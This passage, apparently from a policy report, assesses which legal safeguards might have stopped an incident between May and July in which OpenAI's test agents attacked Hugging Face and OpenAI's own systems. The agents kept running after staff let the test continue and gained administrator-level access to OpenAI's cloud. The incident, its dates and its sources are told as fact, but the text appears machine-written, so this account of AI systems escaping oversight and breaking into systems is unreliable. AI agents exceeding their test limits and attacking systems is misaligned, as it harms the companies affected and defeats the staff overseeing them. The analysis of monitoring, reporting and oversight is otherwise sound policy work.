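California's 15-day deadline would have fallen before the break-in only for the events of May, when the staff involved did not understand what they had seen. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, even a report on the July compromise would have arrived three days before the break-in. An official would still have had to read the report, understand it and be able to act.

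The next table compares the law between May and July with the strongest proposals for each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Law at the time | Strongest proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Government restriction | No clear power to stop an internal test | ARI's plan, under which the government could halt development |
| Peer review and audit | No duty to let anyone in | Embedded evaluators who can see security logs |
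| Whistleblowing | Little protection unless staff foresaw a catastrophe or a breach of law | Protection for reporting any serious danger |
| Liability | Mostly negligence | Strict liability, with a surcharge for the risk of disaster |
| Directors and managers | Directors liable only for bad faith | A named executive who must approve each restart |

A power to halt development would have been useless without a report, so it depends almost entirely on the deadlines above. Occasional inspections would probably also have missed the danger. A team that visited for two weeks every two years, as the nuclear industry's inspectors do, would have had only about an 8% chance of being there at any point between 26 May and 7 July. An embedded evaluator would have been there throughout, but OpenAI's on-call staff saw the traffic and let the test continue, so the evaluator would have needed to judge the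 traffic differently and be able to reach someone senior.

Stronger whistleblower protection would have helped only an employee who was worried. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that anyone wanted to report the danger and was afraid to. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the UN's scientific panel found that engineers did not understand the wider significance of May's traffic until an audit in July. Protection might have mattered more on 27 June if one of the responders disagreed with the advice to continue, but it is unclear from the public account whether anyone did.

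Greater liability might have persuaded OpenAI to build a more secure test environment before May, but it would probably have made little difference after that. The agents were also attacking OpenAI's own systems, so the company already had a strong reason to stop them. Its staff had failed to recognise how serious the problem was, and greater liability would not have changed that unless it had led the company to monitor its tests better.

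Of the five safeguards, a named executive had the best chance of preventing the attack, because on 7 July the most important evidence was in her own company's records and only ten days old. She would have seen that evidence if a rule had required her to read every earlier alert about a system before anyone could restart a test of it after a security incident. The rule might have delayed the tests by only a few days. The board of directors would have been less effective, because it would rarely hear about an alert that the staff on call had judged minor.

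Hugging Face's own security was the check that worked in July. It did not depend on information from OpenAI, but it protected only Hugging Face. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Two days later, OpenAI's agents were still running, and they gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems.

Mehta's proposed government clearinghouse, which would collect reports from developers and pass them to specialist teams, might have helped here if victims could also report to it. When the two companies compared findings on 20 July, Hugging Face said its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. An official who had received a report from OpenAI by 8 July, and one from Hugging Face soon after the break-in, could have connected the two before the agents got into OpenAI's cloud.
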